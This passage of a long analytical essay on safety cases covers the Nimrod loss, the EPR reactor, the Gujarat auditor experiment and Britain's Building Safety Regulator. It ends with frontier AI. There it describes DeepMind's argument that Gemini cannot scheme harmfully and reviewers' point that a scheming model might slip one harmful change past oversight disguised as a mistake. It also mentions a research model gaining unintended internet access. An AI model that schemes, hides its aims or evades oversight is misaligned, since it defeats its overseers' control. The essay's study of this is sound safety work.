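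An assessor also has to understand the machine. Someone who is independent in all four ways but can't read a wiring diagram will pass bad designs as well as good ones.

### When the contractor writes the case

A contractor that writes the safety case for its own product stands to lose money if it concludes that the product is unsafe. Even honest engineers may repeat a mistake from the design, because the assumption behind it still seems obvious to them.

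On the other hand, nobody knows the design as well as the contractor. An outsider has to learn it from documents the contractor supplies, and will have trouble noticing what those documents leave out. This is a good reason to let the contractor write much of the case, but it doesn't justify relying on the contractor to check it.

British nuclear engineers ask for two sets of evidence about complex equipment such as software. Stroud reproduces slides from EDF Energy that explain the method. The manufacturer first shows that it followed good practice, and takes extra measures where it fell short. People independent of the manufacturer then do their own checks, such as analysing the code or running statistical tests. The same technique may not count towards both sets.

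On the patrol boat, the manufacturer's bench test of the smoke detector would belong to the first set. Timing the alarm in the real bay would belong to the second, and the navy could do it without knowing how to design a detector.

### The EPR's protection systems

In 2009, regulators in three countries made the designers of the EPR change the nuclear reactor's control and protection systems. The EPR is a pressurised water reactor made by the French company Areva. Builders were already working on one in Finland and one in France, and Areva and the French utility EDF wanted approval for a British version.

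A reactor's control systems run it in normal conditions, and its safety systems keep it under control when something goes wrong. A safety system that protects against the failure of a control system must not fail along with it. The British, French and Finnish regulators (HSE, ASN and STUK) concluded in their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that the EPR broke this principle because its control and safety systems had too many complex connections.

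The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety in Britain, had sent the companies its detailed objections that April in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). The same company had originally developed the main protection system and its backup, and both ran on computers. Less important systems could send signals into the most important ones, whereas British practice was to let information flow only outwards from a safety system. The control room had no manual controls of the highest safety class.

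HSE compared the companies' reliability claims with those for Sizewell B, an existing British plant:

| Plant | Main protection system | Backup | Claimed chance that both fail when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British EPR, as first proposed | Computer, fails 1 time in 100,000 | Computer, fails 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Sizewell B | Computer, fails 1 time in 10,000 | Hardware | 1 in 10 million, for the most frequent faults |

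Nuclear standards normally allowed no claim of a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 for a system of this kind. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 by testing alone would take 300,000 realistic tests without a failure. The backup belonged to a lower class of equipment, but its figure was at the limit for the highest class.

The combined figure is the product of the other two, which is correct only if the systems fail independently:

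*1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000*

Suppose instead that 1% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared software fault or a bad signal passing between them. The chance of losing both is then at least:

*1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000*

That is 100 times worse than the claim, even if both individual figures are right. The 1% is invented, but it shows why the regulators cared so much about the connections.

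The companies had also studied what would happen if the systems were less reliable than claimed. HSE found from this study that more credible figures would bring the estimated risk close to HSE's limits or above them. So the companies could not easily give up the claims without changing the design.

HSE, ASN and STUK announced in November 2009 that the companies had agreed to change the architecture. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports that HSE later closed the issue after reviewing the modifications.

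Areva pointed out that nobody had questioned whether the EPR was safe, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. The regulators had not shown that the original design would cause an accident, and nobody knows whether it would have. They objected that the companies had not shown it was safe enough. NASA's managers abandoned this strict default, under which a design is unacceptable until shown to be safe enough, before the Challenger launch. The French regulator doubted that EDF could ever show this with the existing architecture and asked it to study alternatives at the same time, according to a rough translation of its letter by the campaign group WISE.

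The challenge worked partly because HSE's staff understood the design and hired an outside technical contractor to help look for further problems. They objected to particular connections and figures, so a general assurance that the reactor was safe would not have answered their objections. They could also point out that the Finnish EPR already had a hardware backup, which made it hard for Areva to argue that adding one to the British design was impractical.

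HSE could also withhold approval, and warned that it might do so if the companies did not resolve the issue. But it did not have to halt the project. Its assessor let the design move to the next stage of review while work on the problem continued, so the companies could cooperate without losing all their progress.

The regulators shared what they found. Finland had first raised questions in December 2008, and HSE sent its April letter to France and planned to send it to Finland and the United States. This made it hard for the companies to dismiss the objections as peculiar to one country. It also helped that construction had not started in Britain, so changes were easier to make there than in Finland and France.

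One case can't show which of these advantages mattered most. But at Montara, an official's power to refuse a well plan didn't help, because the official did not see what was wrong with the plan.

### The evidence from Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, led the inquiry into the crash. British rail operators had safety cases by then, but witnesses told him that many of these documents were of little use.

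Haddon-Cave quoted some of this evidence in his 2017 speech. Brown, an assistant chief inspector of railways, said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Citing personal experience, he said companies had to do the work themselves and involve everyone affected. Being separate from the operator did not make consultants better authors, because they lacked its knowledge and still depended on it for their fees.

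In a report that Cullen commissioned, the consultancy Entec argued that employees who help write a safety case become more committed to it. Senior executives said they had been surprised by how much their employees contributed.

Major Holden, a consultant and former railway inspector, said the auditors had "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. He blamed this partly on a lack of skill and partly on a belief that an audit only had to show compliance with the accepted safety case. Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

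An auditor with that belief might check that managers had briefed drivers once a year about a dangerous signal, as the safety case promised, but would not ask whether yearly briefings were enough.

This evidence is the opinion of experienced people, and Haddon-Cave chose passages that supported his own criticisms of military safety cases. He gave no figures comparing consultants' safety cases with operators' own. The witnesses did not claim that a better safety case would have prevented the rail crash. But they reached much the same conclusions about the railways as he reached about the Nimrod years later, so the problem was probably not unique to the Ministry of Defence.

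### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the plants no longer chose or paid the auditors.

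The existing system had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

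The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

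Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make a false report. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found more honest reporting under the new one. The firms already knew how to measure pollution correctly, and they did it more often when they had a reason to.

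Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A less rigorous comparison suggests the accuracy bonus helped by itself. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The analogy with safety cases is weakest where the assessor must use judgement. Two engineers can measure the pollution from the same chimney a few days apart, but nobody can quickly check a claim that an aircraft will crash less than once in a billion hours. Assessments also go wrong for reasons other than money, and a bonus for accuracy would not have helped an assessor who sincerely believed the Nimrod was safe.

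But a safety case also contains many claims that are as easy to check as a pollution reading. A second assessor could pick 20% of these at random and check them in person. On the Nimrod, the claim that the dry bay had a fire suppression system would have had only a one in five chance of being checked. But the first assessor would have known that someone might check any of the claims, and so would have had a reason to look in the bay.

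### Too few staff or too close to the industry

A regulator that approves a dangerous system may lack the staff to assess it properly, or it may have come to serve the industry it regulates. More staff will help with the first problem, but a captured regulator may use them to approve systems faster.

The direction of a regulator's mistakes doesn't reliably show whether the industry has captured it. A captured regulator should err in the industry's favour, but a busy one may do so too if approving an application takes less work than refusing it. If applications fail unless someone finishes assessing them, a busy regulator causes delays instead, which the industry hates.

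A better test is how officials respond to a serious problem they know about. Officials who are merely overstretched will often miss the problem, but should act when someone shows it to them. If they understand it, have the power to act and still do nothing, capture is a more likely explanation. Japan's nuclear regulator fits this description because it asked companies to write the justification for a decision it had already made in their favour.

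The Gujarat regulator shows why the test is useful. Its staff treated most audit reports as a formality because they thought, correctly, that many were false. This could look like capture, but the staff were willing to punish polluters when they had evidence they trusted. They followed 8,627 inspections of plants in the trial with 4,269 penalties or other actions, ranging from warning letters to orders to cut off a plant's electricity.

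The test doesn't always distinguish capture from a lack of capacity. A regulator can have both problems, as the US Federal Aviation Administration may have had with Boeing. An industry can also cause a staff shortage by lobbying to cut the regulator's budget, so a lack of capacity is sometimes the result of capture.

### Britain's Building Safety Regulator

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Britain later set up the Building Safety Regulator, originally within HSE, to oversee high-rise residential buildings in England. One of its jobs is to assess the safety case reports that owners or managers of occupied buildings submit when applying for a Building Assessment Certificate.

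The regulator started with the buildings it thought were most dangerous, including the tallest blocks and those with the same general type of cladding as Grenfell Tower. Apps's *What is going on with Building Assessment Certificates* gives the length of the reports as ranging from two and a half pages to 732. A few did not mention structural failure at all. Some applicants submitted separate assessments without using them to work out the overall risk. One consultant had been wrongly telling customers that the law required a particular type of fire assessment for every building.

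The regulator decided applications slowly and refused most of those it decided. In a parliamentary answer, *Building Safety Regulator* (2025), the housing minister Samantha Dixon said that by September 2025 it had received applications for 1,402 buildings, granted 79 certificates and refused 273. By 1 December it had received 1,838 applications, approved 166 and refused 448, she reported in *Buildings* (2025). That left 1,224 undecided, up from about 1,050 in September. At the rate of decisions between those dates, clearing them would have taken about a year even with no new applications. Each decision cost £23,084 on average, so deciding them all would have cost about £28 million.

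A later count in a Brocade blog, a weaker source, gives 1,012 decisions, including 658 refusals. That would put the approval rate at 35%, compared with 27% in December.

A refused certificate does not always mean that a building is dangerous, because some owners were refused for having no proper plan for consulting residents. But by July 2025 the regulator had found five buildings that needed urgent action. In one, fire could spread easily between flats, and the person responsible had no plan to fix this and refused to pay for a patrol to watch for fires. The regulator can refuse a certificate and order repairs, but it has no power to empty a building, so it had to go to the local fire service, which threatened to ban people from living there unless the patrol began.

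The regulator also has to approve major building work before it starts, including the replacement of dangerous cladding. These applications are separate from safety case reports but draw on some of the same expertise. In early 2025 about 70% of them were rejected or withdrawn, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025). Many lacked legally required information. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of gateway 2 decisions* reports that a House of Lords committee later criticised delays in the approval process, saying they were making high-rise housing less viable to build.

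The regulator responded by adding capacity. In August 2025 it opened a unit to speed up applications for new buildings, and by May 2026 it was sending batches of applications to outside engineering firms (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data May 2026*, 2026). These firms typically helped it reach a decision within 12 to 14 weeks of receiving a case. The regulator remains responsible for overseeing the firms and has to make sure that they do not assess their own clients' work.

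The Building Safety Regulator made just over 200 decisions in the first quarter of 2025 and expected to make 700 or more in the last, according to its *Building control approval application data December 2025* (2025). The approval rate then rose sharply, reaching 92% (370 of 403 applications) in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). For repairs to existing buildings, such as replacing cladding, the approval rate rose from 32% in November 2025 to 93%, and the typical decision time fell from 44 weeks to 32.

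Applications for internal refurbishments are still a problem. During the same 12 weeks, the regulator received 470 and decided 218. It had 1,116 in progress, which would take more than a year to decide at that rate.

These figures suggest that the regulator's main problem in 2025 was capacity. It refused most of the safety case reports it assessed, which a regulator that served building owners would be unlikely to do, and its output grew when it got more help. The 92% approval rate for building work is harder to interpret. Applicants may have learned what to send, and assessors now try to resolve problems with them before rejecting an application. But the regulator was also under heavy pressure to approve more homes, and it could have reached the same rate by asking fewer difficult questions.

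The regulator could check its approvals by having a separate team reassess a random sample of them, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. It plans to publish figures on its investigations and enforcement, but the public will learn less about the approvals from these, because they cover only problems that someone has already noticed.

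## What accident inquiries prove and whether safety cases make systems safer

Most of the evidence about failed safety cases comes from accident inquiries, where hindsight can make a mistake look more obvious than it was. Inquiries also leave out systems that had equally poor safety cases but no accidents, so they can't show by themselves whether safety cases do more good than harm.

### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

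*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, in which students at Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The students estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group was not told what had happened. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the real one, so three of the four read a false ending.

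Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% in the group with no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened thought it had been more likely than those who read no ending did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

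The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator who knows that a hot duct destroyed an aircraft may likewise give too much weight to every old report about ducts.

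Some of this could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about what was likely. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had read no ending, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

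People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen there. Months later, if people believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. This is a problem for inquiries that rely on what witnesses say they thought years earlier.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 study and two failures. The successful attempt, in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Fischhoff's subjects were also students, not accident investigators.

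### Hindsight in the Nimrod findings

At the inquest, a lawyer asked Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Nimrod project team, whether the aircraft was safe to fly. He replied that the simple answer was "no", "because we had an accident", according to BBC News' *Nimrod downed by 'design fault'*. That reasoning is weak, because a system with an acceptably low risk can still crash. Haddon-Cave reasoned similarly in his 2013 speech when he called the loss "an accident waiting to happen". The fleet had flown with its dangerous combination of equipment for about 17 years. One loss in that time is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one every 670 years to one every three years. That range is probably too pessimistic, since people study the Nimrod's record only because one burned.

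One way to guard against hindsight is to ask whether each criticism would still hold if XV230 had landed safely.

| Criticism in the review | Would it hold without the crash? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left hazard H73 unfinished and hid how much work remained | Yes, the company's own records showed the unfinished work |
| QinetiQ signed off reports that its staff had not read | Yes |
| The project team rated H73 "Tolerable" on a flawed basis | Yes, people could have checked the claims about the bay by looking inside |
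| The duct rupture on XV227 should have been a "wake up call" | Partly, because it is easier to pick out from other faults after the fire |

Hazard H73 is the best evidence against dismissing the review as hindsight. BAE Systems' engineers had recorded before the accident that their assessment of it was unfinished, and the need to finish it was clear without knowing about the crash.

The team had to assess all the hazards competently, and H73, a fire hazard in a bay full of fuel pipes, deserved early attention. A defender of the team could point out that 40% of the hazards were open, so H73 stands out only in retrospect, but the team's duty did not depend on guessing which hazard would kill 14 people.

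### What selection hides

Suppose investigators find open hazards in the safety cases of four out of five aircraft that crashed. Open hazards are a serious warning if only one in ten aircraft that never crashed had them, but they don't help predict crashes if four out of five did. The investigators can't tell which is true, because they only examine aircraft that crashed.

Haddon-Cave thought the faults in the Nimrod's safety case were common in military safety cases. The more common they were, the less they explain why this aircraft burned and others did not. The difference was probably the Nimrod's design. A bad safety case does the most damage when the system has a serious flaw that a good safety case would have found, and one disaster can't show how often that happens.

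### Finding what the model predicts

An inquiry's findings also depend on its authors' ideas about how accidents happen. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg and colleagues (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manuals' assumptions about which factors matter and how they combine. They did not measure how far investigators depart from the manuals in practice. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that people often reinterpret an accident to fit the theory of safety they already hold, so even a disaster may not prove the theory wrong.

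Haddon-Cave used a well-known model of this kind, the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Aerossurance reproduces the review's diagram of it. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that NASA and Lord Cullen were among those who had helped his team. NASA had lost two Shuttles partly for organisational reasons, and Cullen had criticised how companies managed safety, so both were likely to direct attention to management. The review did find that the organisational causes of the Nimrod loss were similar to those of the Challenger and Columbia losses.

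The parallels may well be real, since the ministry's own documents show the cuts and the distraction. But a different model could have led to different advice. The review's recommendations cover eight areas, including personnel, procurement and safety culture, but not design, even though three pieces of design work had brought the fuel and the hot duct together.

### Whether a proper safety case would have saved XV230

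According to the executive summary reproduced by Parallel Project Training, Haddon-Cave was certain that the loss "would have been avoided" if the safety case had been written with proper skill and care. That would have required a competent team to find the danger and rate it as serious, the RAF to act before September 2006, and that action to prevent the fire. If each of these four steps were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%.

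The weakest step in the argument that the accident "would probably have been avoided" is the assumption that the RAF would have acted in time. It turned off the hot duct soon after the accident, but 14 deaths had made that decision much easier. *Nimrod design faults highlighted* (Maffett, 2008) reports that the RAF had already lost a Tornado when fuel soaked into the lagging around a hot pipe and caught fire. An RAF board of inquiry made a recommendation that should have led to a follow-up on the Nimrod, but nobody followed it up. The Tornado fire shows that a competent team could have recognised the danger, but also that the RAF could leave a clear warning unanswered. A high rating in the Nimrod's own safety case would have been harder to ignore, so the conclusion is fair.

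According to the review, XV230 would probably have been scrapped or stripped for conversion by 2006 if the Nimrod's replacement had not been late. Removing any one necessary condition prevents an accident, so even if a good safety case would also have saved the aircraft, the bad one was not necessarily the main cause.

### The dispute with the coroner

Andrew Walker, the assistant deputy coroner for Oxfordshire, completed the inquest into the deaths in May 2008, more than a year before the review came out. According to an attendee's notes in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Walker blamed fuel leaks and saw no evidence that fuel from an overflow had entered the bay. Haddon-Cave, who favoured the overflow explanation, said Walker's finding fitted neither the realistic probabilities nor the evidence before him. This seems harsh, because Haddon-Cave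 had evidence that emerged later and still considered a leaking coupling "a realistic possibility".

Walker and Haddon-Cave also disagreed about what ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires. Walker recommended that the Nimrods stop flying until their risks were ALARP, which the project team did not expect until the end of 2008. The government refused at once. Haddon-Cave said that Walker had misunderstood the term, because "reasonably practicable" allows a reasonable time to reduce a risk.

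Haddon-Cave had the better argument about grounding the fleet. By May 2008 the RAF had removed the main danger by turning off the hot duct and suspending air-to-air refuelling, and Maffett says forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had no immediate replacement for the Nimrod. But an operator can easily extend "a reasonable time", so one who relies on it should set a deadline and show that the risk is tolerable until then.

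Some of Walker's language was too strong. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* quotes his view that the aircraft had never been airworthy since it entered service in 1969. That view is hard to reconcile with his finding that the changes for the MR2 version, about ten years later, had made it unsafe.

Haddon-Cave also rejected Walker's charge of a "cavalier" approach to safety, because he thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure, not indifference. According to Maffett, Walker used the word about the lack of follow-up after the Tornado fire, where it seems fairer. Haddon-Cave himself described the production of the safety case as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

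They did agree about the safety case. Walker thought a properly kept hazard log would have revealed the design flaw, and could not understand how the safety case's authors had assumed the bay had a fire suppression system. Their agreement makes the criticism more credible, because it does not depend on which of them was right about the fuel. But the two inquiries were not independent, because both took place after the crash and drew on much of the same evidence.

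### Naming people

Investigators of civil air accidents normally avoid assigning blame, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. Haddon-Cave named people because the government had asked him to "assess where responsibility lies".

Nobody went on trial. Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* cites a book by Trish Knight, whose son died in the crash. An RAF investigator told her that Baber had answered "no comment" to every question and that nearly everyone else approached for a statement had refused to help. BAE Systems said its employees were not legally obliged to take part.

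Opponents of blame would predict this silence, but a police investigation that could end in a court martial makes people cautious even if no report has named them. Front-line reporting did not fall after the review. RAF staff filed more than 1,000 error reports in the following year, compared with 10 in 2008, though a new reporting system may explain most of the increase.

### The British offshore record

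Britain's offshore industry should provide better evidence than a single crash, because from 1993 the law required every installation to have a safety case. HSE, the regulator, produced *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* as part of its normal policy of checking the effects of major new laws. Its main result, published in 1995 and reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, was that the safety case regime had reduced the average risk to an individual by about 70%.

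The 70% came from a sample of the operators' own figures. An operator estimates risk partly from what its engineers believe about the equipment. If they wrongly believe that a module has a working fire system, the estimated risk falls but the workers are no safer. The figure is therefore good evidence that operators thought they had reduced the risk, but much weaker evidence that the risk actually fell.

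The spending figures are more persuasive. Complying with the safety case regulations cost the industry £1.2–1.4 billion. Carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations cost £2.3–2.6 billion. About 80% of that, roughly £2 billion, went on better hardware for the installations, which is hard to dismiss as paper safety.

It is less clear how much of this the safety case regime caused. *Oil & Gas Journal*'s "U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety" reports that operators added 57 subsea isolation systems after Piper Alpha, at a cost of more than £250 million. These systems can stop oil or gas in a pipeline from feeding a fire on the platform. Operators used safety assessments to decide where to put them, which supports the idea that analysis leads to real improvements. But the disaster had just killed 167 people, and operators might have bought much of the equipment under any system of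 regulation.

Deaths are a poor measure of the regime's effect. Piper Alpha killed so many people that almost any later period looks safer. Even if no major disaster had occurred between mid-1993 and the end of 2026, the rule of three would exclude only disaster rates higher than about one every 11 years.

Gas releases are more useful, because they happen often enough to count and any large one could cause an explosion. But HSE's detailed database of releases starts in October 1992, only months before the regulations took effect, so it has almost no data from before them. A fall since then could reflect better technology, other new rules or less activity. Suppose yearly releases fell from 200 to 100 while the amount of work offshore fell by 40%. Releases per unit of work would have fallen by only 17%. Changes in how fully operators report releases could also distort the trend in either direction.

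Later official studies also had trouble making a clean comparison. In 1996 the government began requiring independent people to verify the equipment most important to safety. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification of elements critical* tried to compare this with the older certificates of fitness by supposing that the old system had continued. That is the right comparison, but nobody could observe what would have happened under the old system.

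HSE gave the 2005 version of the safety case regulations a "very 'light touch'" review because no operator still had duties under them. For the 2015 version, it relied on a European Commission study instead of paying for new research. Both decisions saved money, but neither review was designed to find out whether safety cases had reduced accidents.

### Whether safety cases work

NASA funded wider research on the question. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed methods for evaluating them. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can be about any important property of a system, such as security. In 2017 they reported on the benefits that supporters claim for assurance cases.

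Twelve examples can show what people use safety cases for, but not what would have happened without them. Methods for evaluating a safety case help a reader decide whether its argument is good. Even with an excellent method, an engineer might not know whether the money spent on the case would have been better spent on inspections.

Supporters such as Cullen, Haddon-Cave and Kelly say that a safety case makes an operator think. To explain why a fire in an aircraft bay would go out, someone has to find out whether the bay has an extinguisher. Once the claim is in writing, a mechanic who knows it is wrong can correct it. On this view, the Nimrod team failed because it wrote the document without doing this thinking.

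This is a good account of how safety cases could help, but if every success counts as a real safety case and every failure as a badly written one, no evidence could count against them. A government that requires safety cases has to judge them by what ordinary organisations produce under ordinary deadlines.

Sceptics such as Leveson can agree that a careful safety case is useful. They can still object that nobody has shown that typical ones are, and that a signed document may stop people from looking further. Writing it also takes time that engineers could spend examining the machine.

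Both sides could be right about different safety cases. Suppose 100 systems each have one serious hidden flaw. Without safety cases, staff find 20 of them through inspections and near misses. With safety cases, staff relax and find only one in ten of the flaws the safety cases miss.

| | No safety cases | Poor safety cases | Good safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by the safety cases | 0 | 5 | 30 |
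| Flaws found later by staff | 20 | About 10 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | About 15 | 37 |

On these figures, safety cases must reveal at least 12 of the 100 flaws to do more good than harm. The dispute is mainly about how many serious flaws safety cases reveal and how much less carefully people check for flaws once a safety case has reassured them. Nobody has measured either well.

### A study that could settle it

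Testing safety cases by counting major accidents would take far too long. Suppose an offshore installation has one every 1,000 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 installation-years with safety cases and as many without. A country with 300 installations would need more than 300 years to collect that much data.

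Researchers could get an answer sooner by hiding known flaws in a realistic design and randomly assigning teams of engineers to write a safety case, check the design against detailed rules, or try to show that it is dangerous. All teams would have the same time and money. If 30% of teams using one method found a hazard and 50% using another did, about 90 teams per method would usually be enough to detect the difference.

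The researchers should also ask managers, before and after they read each team's work, how confident they are in the design. If safety cases give false comfort, managers' confidence will rise even when the team has missed the flaws. The trial would still be artificial, because the teams would not face four years of commercial pressure and the planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones.

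A regulator introducing safety cases to a new industry could test whether they improve actual conditions. It would group sites by how dangerous they seem, then draw lots within each group to decide which half must write safety cases first. A year or two later, inspectors who did not know which sites had written one would visit a random sample from both halves and count serious defects in the equipment, ignoring the paperwork.

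The pollution trial in Gujarat showed that a regulator can take part in an experiment of this kind. England's Building Safety Regulator started with the buildings it thought most dangerous, which was sensible but meant that early and late buildings could not be compared fairly. Hospitals would suit such a trial because they have many similar wards, and medication errors are common enough for researchers to measure harm directly.

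## How the same failures could appear in safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Safety cases for these models are a recent idea. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all written safety arguments of some kind, although few would count as full safety cases.

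### What the companies had in place at the end of 2026

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

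A Chinese-language article by Bu Shuqing, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's review process for training runs. Once the safety argument is complete, another member of the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them.

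The dissent report makes it someone's job to attack the argument, something the Nimrod's independent adviser never properly did. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model.

On 18 November, OpenAI described further checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one review before employees can use it and another before its release. The company also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This means it had published its guidelines during the pause.

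Anthropic writes risk reports in which it assesses the dangers from its models. Google DeepMind has published a structured argument about one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in enough detail for outsiders to examine each step.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

An AI model is "scheming" if it hides its real abilities and aims while pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) reports work by the safety lab Apollo Research, with METR, Britain's AI Safety Institute and others, on how a developer might argue that a model does not pose this danger.

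DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini had good intentions, which would have been much harder. It argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming when used inside the company:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

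The third statement follows from the first two. DeepMind supported the second with tests of each ability. For the first, it cited published research and compared the model to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI model under similar oversight would also need exceptional stealth.

### What the outside reviewers found

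*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues in April 2026, critiques that safety case in detail. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months altogether. They knew about system safety, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case.

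Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. Together they drew up a model of the system, listed ways it could cause harm, searched for defeaters (doubts that could undermine a step in the argument) and checked whether the cited research supported the claims. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases to try to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

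The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deploying Gemini or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the document was meant as research.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without some threshold, nobody could say what evidence would prove the main claim wrong.

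The paper also did not describe the system or its use. The reviewers did not know whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that might be added to it. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A safety case applies only to a stated use and environment, so this gap affects every later step.

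The most serious weakness was in the first premise, that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees, which they called "an intuitive analogy".

They also found counter-examples in which a single bad change got past ordinary controls without stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

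Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts, but that one example is enough to refute the general claim about people under ordinary oversight. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate scheming. Unlike an honest engineer, a schemer has something to hide, but a scheming model with the right access might need to make only one harmful change that looked like a mistake. That would take much less stealth than the most skilled humans are capable of.

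The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. In their main text they gave these judgements in words rather than numbers, because any estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

Better tests alone could not have fixed the argument. As an invented example, suppose the tests justify 80% confidence that Gemini lacks the stealth and 80% confidence that it lacks the awareness. If the two doubts are independent, there is a 4% chance that it has both abilities, so the second premise is 96% likely to be true. If the first premise is only 70% likely to be true, the chance that both premises are true is about 67%. Perfect tests would raise that only to 70%.

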